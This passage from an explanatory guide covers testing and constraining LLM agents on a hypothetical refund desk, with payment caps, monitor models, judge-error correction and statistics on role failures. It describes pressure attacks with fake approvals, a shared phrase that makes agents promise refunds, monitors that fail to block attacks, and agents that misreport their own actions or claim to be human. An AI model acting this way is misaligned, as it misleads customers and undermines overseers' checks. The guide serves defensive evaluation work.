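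Narrow permissions limit how far an error can spread. Suppose the payment program sends refunds only to the card used for the order, never refunds more than the order cost, and pays out at most $500 a day without a person's approval. Even if both models failed at every request, the shop would lose no more than $500 a day in refunds. This limit holds for any model and any customer, so the shop doesn't need to estimate how often the role fails. But it also delays some legitimate refunds. If a faulty batch of kettles comes back and each customer is owed $60, the ninth customer that day has to wait for a person to approve the refund.

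Approval by a separate party helps only to the extent that the two parties make different mistakes. If the front-desk agent sends a bad request in 5% of conversations, the reviewer misses 10% of bad requests, and their errors are independent, 0.5% of conversations end in a bad refund. If the stories that fool the agent also fool the reviewer, the figure could be as high as 5%. Two instances of the same model are likely to share some weaknesses, as the shopkeeper and its manager did, so a program or a person is better for the most important checks. It is also harder for a customer to persuade a reviewer that never sees her messages.

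Guo and colleagues added a monitor, another instance of the trained model that blocked replies which broke the ranking. Human attackers succeeded on 19 of 268 tasks (7.1%) with the monitor and 31 of 265 (11.7%) without it, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. In a separate test, an attacking model that kept learning made slower progress when the monitor was in place.

None of these limits makes the model more likely to keep its role. They can block a payment, but they can't make the front-desk agent ask for a missing order number or stop it from telling a customer that her refund is on its way. They also cover only the routes the builder thought of, and an agent that keeps trying to finish its task may find another. They don't help with the simulated customer, whose failures don't involve payments or permissions. To keep that model in its role, the shop has to rely on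 the role prompt, reminders or training, and measure whether they work.

### The measured effects side by side

These results come from different models, tasks and scales, so the sizes of the effects don't rank the methods.

| Method | What it acts on | Measured effect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reminder | The model's input | Decline slowed by 22–27% | Drift continues |
| Whole role prompt repeated | The model's input | Decline slowed by 35–38% | Drift continues |
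| Instruction on the behaviour that drifted | The model's input | Decline slowed by 87% | The same ratings guided and scored it |
| Role stated before each reply | The model's own output | Echoing down to about 9% | Not tested on the model that echoed most |
| ATC | Each message between agents | Messages that fit the role up from 78.2% to 93.5% | How much of the task gain comes from roles |
| Reinforcement learning for consistency | The weights | Consistency up by 21–59% | The reward was also the main score |
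| Self-teaching | The weights | 5.2 points lost between turns 10 and 60, against 22.0 for imitation | Tested on fictional characters |
| Instruction ranking | The weights | Robustness up from 84.1% to 94.1% | Drift without a conflicting instruction |
| Activation capping | The activations | Harmful answers down by nearly 60% | Protects only the assistant persona |
| Fixed formats in a team | The form of each message | Accuracy changed by −2.3 to +1.8 points | Some runs never finish |
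| Second model as monitor | Replies before release | Successful attacks down from 11.7% to 7.1% | The difference may be chance |
| Permissions and payment caps | What the output can cause | No rate measured; losses on the capped route can't exceed the cap | Whether the model keeps its role |

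## What should be tested before the work has serious consequences?

The refund desk now has role prompts, fixed formats and a cap on payments. Before real customers use it, the shop needs to know how often each component leaves its role and what happens to the refund when it does. The shop can't get this from published failure rates, because they come from other models, prompts and customers. It has to decide which failures count and how many it would accept, then test its own desk over many runs.

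### Criteria that a transcript can fail

A usable test criterion names the event and the evidence, so that two people who read the same transcript reach the same verdict. "The front-desk agent must not promise money" works well in a role contract but is too vague for a test, because one reader will count "you should have your $60 back soon" as a promise and another won't.

| Part of the contract | Criterion for the front-desk agent | Evidence | Checked by |
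|---|---|---|---|
| Must | Looks up the order before requesting a refund | Log of tool calls | Program |
| Must | Requests no more than the customer paid | Request and order record | Program |
| Must not | Tells the customer that a refund is approved or certain before the reviewer approves it | Messages and time of approval | Judge |
| Must not | Writes as the customer or the reviewer | Messages | Judge |
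| May | Gives a customer her own order number if she asks | Messages | Judge |

An agent fails the last criterion by refusing, so that row catches one that has become too cautious.

A program should do the checking wherever it can, using the log rather than the agent's account of what it did. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave tool-using agents the same requests several times. The agents were fairly consistent in which tools they used and in what order (a score of 0.87), but less so in the values they entered (0.69). At the refund desk, those values include the refund amount, so a test that only confirms that the agent looked up the order before requesting a refund would miss an agent that sometimes enters $66 for a $60 refund.

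The judge's scoring sheet needs a line for every criterion the judge has to check. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe a test whose scoring sheet lacked some of these lines. Their company's agent takes food and drink orders by chat, and a judge scored its test conversations for intent, brand voice and personalisation. The automatic pass-or-fail check failed none of the 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 defects in them. Common problems in their tests were orders that went wrong at the confirmation step and carts with items the customer hadn't asked for.

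The judge's notes covered much of this. They flagged a possible bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes described trouble with a confirmation or a cart. The scoring sheet had no category for either, so the judge marked 113 of the 114 as faults of brand voice. Its scores couldn't have changed the result, because the pass-or-fail check depended only on crashes and a few fixed rules. The zero is therefore evidence that the test was badly set up, and tells us little about how well a model can judge. It also comes from one system, and a single analyst supplied the human verdicts for that batch.

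The shop should score role fidelity and task success separately and then look at them together. Suppose 300 test conversations come out like this:

| | Kept its role | Broke its role |
|---|---|---|
| Right outcome | 270 | 15 |
| Wrong outcome | 9 | 6 |

Task success is 95% and role fidelity is 93%. The success rate alone would hide the 15 conversations in the top right, where the task succeeded but the agent broke its role. The agent may have promised money in all of them and been lucky with the reviewer. The 9 in the bottom left need a different repair, perhaps adding a missing tool or fixing a badly written policy, because the agent did what its contract asked and the task still failed.

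### Which conversations to run

The test should cover the whole component as it will run in service, with its tools, its permissions and the surrounding program. That includes the code that trims long histories, since a mistake there could remove the role prompt.

It also needs several different customers. Changing only the model that played the customer moved one agent's success rate by 15 points, so the shop should have at least two or three models from different developers play the customer, and some people too. A set of fixed messages is also useful, because it lets the shop test two versions of the agent on the same words.

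The shop can use its own correspondence to set realistic lengths for test conversations. If one conversation in twenty runs past 40 messages, some of the test conversations need to be that long. Using snapshot-then-probe on real conversations can save time.

Under pressure, the simulated customer repeats her demand, claims that a colleague has already agreed or pastes in a fake approval. The tools should fail in some tests as well. If the order system refuses access, the agent should stop and report it. To separate the effect of pressure from that of length, which the ten-turn attacks on support agents couldn't do, the shop can cross them:

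| | Calm customer | Pressing customer |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 messages | 75 conversations | 75 conversations |
| About 40 messages | 75 conversations | 75 conversations |

If failures appear only in the bottom right, the agent fails only when length and pressure are combined. But groups of 75 will show only large differences.

The reviewer needs its own test. The shop can take requests that the front-desk agent wrote and change one fact in some of them, such as the purchase date, so that it knows the right verdict in advance. The test should count wrong refusals as well as wrong approvals, because a reviewer that rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

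### How many failures the shop can accept

Suppose the agent completes 300 independent conversations without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of that would be 0.99 to the power 300, or about 5%. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. After a test with no failures, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs.

At 1,000 conversations a day, a 1% failure rate means ten failures a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm each failure does, so the shop should use that harm to decide how large the test needs to be. The accepted numbers below are examples of what a shop might choose.

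| Failure | Harm | Accepted | Rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again for a detail the customer has given | Annoyance | 20 a day | 2% | 150 |
| Promises a refund that the reviewer then refuses | About $60, if the shop honours the promise | 2 a day | 0.2% | 1,500 |
| Reveals another customer's address | Possible danger to that person | 1 a year | 0.0003% | About 1.1 million |

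A shop won't run a million test conversations, so it has to prevent the last failure through permissions, for example by letting the agent open only the logged-in customer's orders. The shop then only has to test that the permission works.

The shop needs fewer test runs for failures that mostly happen under pressure. Suppose one customer in twenty presses for a promise, and the agent never makes one otherwise. The overall rate stays below 0.2% if the agent gives in to fewer than 4% of the customers who press, and 75 conversations with such customers in which it makes no promise would support that. The smaller number of runs depends on both assumptions, so the shop should check them against real transcripts.

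One failure in 300 runs raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, and the shop would need about 475 runs with only one failure to get back to 1%. It should decide the number of runs beforehand instead of adding more after a disappointing result. If it changes the prompt after a failure, it needs new complaints for the next test, because a prompt adjusted until it passes 300 particular conversations may not do as well on others.

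### Repeated runs and shared failures

The bound of 1% assumes 300 independent runs. Running 30 complaints ten times each doesn't provide them.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show the difference with simulated data. They drew 20 tasks, each with its own random chance of success, and simulated 20 attempts at each. Treating all 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 0.025 for the average success rate. Accounting for the grouping of results by task gave 0.073, 2.9 times as large. The 400 attempts gave about as much information about the average as 47 independent ones would.

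Real complaints probably differ less in difficulty than these random tasks, so the shop would lose less. In the worst case, each complaint either always works or always fails. Thirty complaints without a failure then give an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate, no matter how often the shop repeats them. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, more attempts can't correct a set of tasks that doesn't represent the real ones. To estimate that rate, the shop should run many different complaints once each.

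Repeats answer another question, which is whether the desk treats the same complaint the same way every time. The usual measure is pass^k, the probability that all *k* attempts at a task succeed. If a batch of kettles is faulty and the desk handles that complaint correctly 99% of the time, the chance that it gets 20 such customers right is 0.99 to the power 20, or 82%. A tester who has run a task *n* times, with *c* successes, can estimate pass^k as

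$$\text{pass}^k \approx \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

This is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. With 18 successes in 20 runs and *k* = 5, that is 8,568 of 15,504 groups, or 55%. Raising the observed 90% success rate to the fifth power gives 59%, but this method gives slightly too high an estimate on average.

For several tasks, the tester has to calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results, because raising the overall success rate to the power *k* can give a badly wrong answer. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o completed 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single run and 25% on all eight runs. If every run had an independent 61% chance of success, all eight would succeed only 2% of the time. GPT-4o is an old model, but the gap shows that its failures were spread unevenly across tasks, with some tasks almost always succeeding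 and others seldom.

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) likewise notes that the simple power holds only if runs are independent, and that they often aren't. The shop's front-desk agents are all copies of one model with the same prompt, so a phrase that makes one copy promise a refund will probably work on the others. An average of ten failures a day could then mean none for weeks and hundreds on the day someone posts the phrase online. A test based on last month's complaints would not reveal this risk, so the shop also needs an alarm for sudden rises in refunds.

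Shared failures also weaken the reviewer's check on the front desk, so the shop should measure how often the reviewer catches the front desk's actual mistakes, not just the reviewer's average accuracy.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Suppose people have checked the judge and found that it flags 90% of real failures (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of sound conversations (its specificity). If it then flags 10% of the test conversations, some of those flags will be false alarms, and the judge will have missed some real failures.

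*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

In this example, the estimated true failure rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.05 / 0.85, which is about 5.9%. In 1,000 conversations with 59 real failures, the judge would flag about 53 of the failures and about 47 of the 941 sound conversations, so nearly half of the 100 observed flags would be false.

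If the judge flags only 5% of conversations, the formula gives an estimated failure rate of zero. A judge with this specificity would flag that many even if the agent never failed, so there may have been no failures at all.

The accuracy of the corrected rate depends on how well the judge's two error rates were measured. When failures are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate. Suppose the shop measured both rates on 200 conversations, of which 20 were real failures. The judge flagged 18 of the 20 and passed 171 of the other 180. With so few cases, its true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 97%. If the judge then flags 10% of conversations, the corrected failure rate ranges from about 1% to 8%, even if the sensitivity is exactly right.

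*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a real judge, GPT-5.4, which had to decide whether two comments from scientific reviews were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The researchers then applied those rates to 65,704 pairs. Some of these were pairs of human comments, which the labelled set didn't include, so the researchers had to assume the judge was equally accurate on them.

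The shop faces the same problem when it changes the front-desk model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing a judge's error rates for another model assumes those rates stay the same. A new model might make its promises in vaguer language that the judge misses, so people should label some of the new model's conversations too. The paper also warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is only a little better than chance.

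No formula can correct the results of a check that never flags anything. Zhang and colleagues point out that with an observed rate of 0%, the correction yields no failures, even though people had found 23. The shop can spot such a check more easily because its judge, with a specificity of 95%, should raise about 15 false alarms in 300 flawless conversations. If it flagged nothing, that would mean the judge or its connection to the test was broken.

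### What people have to read

The bound of 1% requires a test with no failures. A judge that raises false alarms can't establish that by itself, so people have to read every conversation it flags on a serious criterion. In 300 conversations, that might be 15 to 30 transcripts. If none contains a real failure, the bound is about 1.1% instead of 1%, because checking 300 conversations with a judge that catches 90% of failures is equivalent to checking 270 with one that catches them all.

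That calculation relies on the 90%, which the shop can't measure by reading only flagged conversations. Reading a random sample of the unflagged ones helps, but the shop would have to read many to find the missed failures. In the example with 59 real failures, about 6 would be among 900 unflagged conversations, so a reader who sampled 100 of them would find fewer than one on average.

A quicker way to test the judge is to plant failures. A tester can take 100 transcripts in which the agent followed its rules, edit each so that it breaks one, then mix them with unedited transcripts and see how many the judge flags. Edited failures may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the shop should also add every real failure it finds to the set.

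Human annotators also miss defects. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators label 80 conversations independently, without seeing the judge's scores. They agreed on 72, or 90%, but that rate is high mainly because most conversations had no defect. One annotator reported 15 defects and the other 9, and only 8 of these were the same. In seven of the eight disagreements, one annotator had missed a real defect. For serious criteria, two people should therefore read each transcript separately and then settle their differences.

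### When the parts work but the system doesn't

Suppose the front-desk agent writes a correct request in 97% of its tests and the reviewer gives the right verdict in 97% of its tests. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimated success rate of 94% for the pair. This calculation is valid only if their errors are independent and the reviewer was tested on requests like the ones this front desk will send. It also leaves out misunderstandings between the two agents, which neither test can show.

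*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such misunderstandings can lower performance. In the study, 32 models had to find a route through small mazes. In one condition, a model worked alone with two incomplete maps of the maze. Each hid about half the squares, but together they showed everything. In another, two copies of the model got one map each and had to agree on every move. The score is roughly the share of the route completed, with 1 for reaching the goal.

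Nearly all the models did worse in pairs than alone. GPT-4.1 mini could solve mazes by itself, but two copies of it scored only 0.39. Its results with a stronger model, o3, also depended on who spoke first:

| Opens the conversation | Replies | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | o3 | 0.88 |
| o3 | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | o3 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 |

o3 set out a coordinate system and described its whole map when it opened the conversation, but when replying to GPT-4.1 mini, it tended to copy the weaker model's vaguer style. In another conversation, one copy of Grok 3 gave positions with the row first while its partner put the column first, and neither noticed at first. The refund desk could fail the same way over a date. If the front-desk agent writes 4/5 for 4 May and the reviewer reads it as 5 April, a valid refund may look a month too late, even though each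 agent would pass its own tests.

Testing a component against a copy of itself can also understate how well it works with other models. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.48, but Sonnet 4 scored 0.86 when Gemini 2.5 Flash opened the conversation. Part of the low score may be a grading error, because copies of Sonnet sometimes split up to explore separately and the scoring program couldn't track them.

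The maze study has no division of jobs, so it measures coordination rather than role fidelity. The models working alone got a chance to review their answers, which may explain some of the gap. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and two copies of GPT-5, one of the newest, scored 0.99, so current models may have little trouble with mazes of this size.

An operator who watches only for crashes can miss most of a system's failures. In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 12 multi-agent systems at least 20 times each and recorded the calls between agents. About 75% of the failures they classified were silent, meaning the system finished normally but returned something plausible that was wrong or incomplete. The rest were mostly empty answers, errors and timeouts.

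That 75% is a share of failures, not of runs, and it relies on an LLM judge. Ma and colleagues gave the same final answers to other judges, which often agreed on whether a run had failed but disagreed on the type of failure. A judge that sees only the final text can also miss a failure. In some runs, one agent found the right answer, but another kept rejecting it until time ran out. Because the correct answer was in the transcript, the judge could mistake the run for a success.

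Ma and colleagues also found that the exchanges between agents were mostly the same across repeated runs (a similarity of 0.86), but their order varied more (0.65). Order matters at the refund desk, where approval has to come before payment. The one system in the study with a fixed turn order scored 1.0 on both measures, which is a good reason to let a program rather than a model decide when the reviewer runs.

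To test the whole system, the shop can run complaints through the desk from start to finish, with the real payment program connected to a test account. After each complaint, a program compares what the customer was told, what the reviewer decided, how much money moved and what the order record now shows. Any mismatch is a failure, even if every message reads well. The shop can then serve 50 real customers a day while a person confirms each payment. After six days it will have 300 real conversations, without having made any payment on the reviewer's verdict alone.

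### Retesting after a change of model

Suppliers replace their models every few months, and a shop will usually reuse its old role prompt with the new model. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) propose a test of whether the component still behaves the same. Even an unchanged model gives slightly different results each time, so they run the old configuration twice and use the difference as a baseline. They count a change of model as drift only if the difference it makes is larger than the baseline and too large to be chance.

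The test used three open models, GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each got the same description of a rule-abiding office assistant and the same three memories of having resisted pressure. There were 96 items from 12 regulated fields. In each run, the model first described how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then chose an action in a specific case, and then faced a challenge to its choice. Each model ran every item five times in each of four versions of the set-up, including a repeat run and one without the description and memories, for a total of 5,760 runs.

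| Change of model | Difference in compliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GLM and Gemma | 3.3 points | 0.7 to 6.2 |
| Gemma and DeepSeek | 2.5 points | 0.1 to 5.3 |
| GLM and DeepSeek | 0.7 points | −1.8 to 3.5 |

Reloading the same model changed compliance by at most 0.8 percentage points. Differences between models were larger. Gemma broke the rules in 2.9% of runs and GLM in 6.2%, a gap of only 3.3 points, but a shop that switched from Gemma to GLM would have about twice as many violations.

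Asking the models beforehand would not have revealed this, because in every run the judge rated the model's stated commitment to the rules as strong or absolute. The question was general, and a more specific one might have worked better, but a stated commitment is no substitute for testing. The description and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but made no measurable difference to the other two models, so a role prompt that works on one model may have no effect on another.

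The evidence for the 2.5-point difference is weak, since its interval almost reaches zero and Kang and colleagues didn't adjust for making several comparisons. Their rule for passing a model is a bigger problem for the shop. They treat GLM and DeepSeek as interchangeable because the difference could be chance, but the interval still allows a gap of 3.5 points, which is larger than the gap between GLM and Gemma that they count as drift. Under this rule, nearly any new model would pass a small test.

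The shop should instead decide beforehand how much worse it will allow the new model to be, and run enough conversations to detect a difference of that size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%, it needs about 2,300 independent conversations with each version. It would need fewer if it concentrated on customers who press the model, because they cause more failures.

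The average can also stay the same when the new model handles broken kettles better and late parcels worse. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore runs each task several times under both conditions and compares the results task by task. The shop has to keep the customer model and the judge the same during this comparison, or it won't know which change caused the difference. It should retest in the same way after changing the role prompt, a tool or the refund policy.

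### What standards and law require

The strictest duties in the European Union's AI Act cover uses it lists as high-risk and, after a postponement, apply from December 2027. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, a provider will have to test it against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance. The system must also log events automatically, allow people to oversee it, and perform consistently throughout its life. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but whether a new model counts as a substantial modification will depend on the case.

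The list includes managing workers but not running an ordinary shop's refund desk. An agent that recommended dismissing a worker in Europe, as Luna did in San Francisco, would therefore probably fall under these rules. A separate duty requires systems that deal directly with people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. This is close to a rule about keeping a role, and Claudius would have broken it when it told customers about its blazer.

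In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to measure a system's performance in conditions similar to real use and to document the limits of those measurements. In 2026 NIST began work on standards for AI agents, with an emphasis on security, identity and how agents from different makers work together.

Neither the Act nor the Framework sets a test of role fidelity. Both leave the choice of measures largely to the organisation, so a company could meet an accuracy requirement with a high task success rate and never count the promises its agent made before approval. But the Act requires thresholds chosen in advance, and these can cover role criteria as well as other measures. A company with a high-risk system could set a threshold allowing promises before approval in at most 0.2% of conversations, and would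 then have to test for it.
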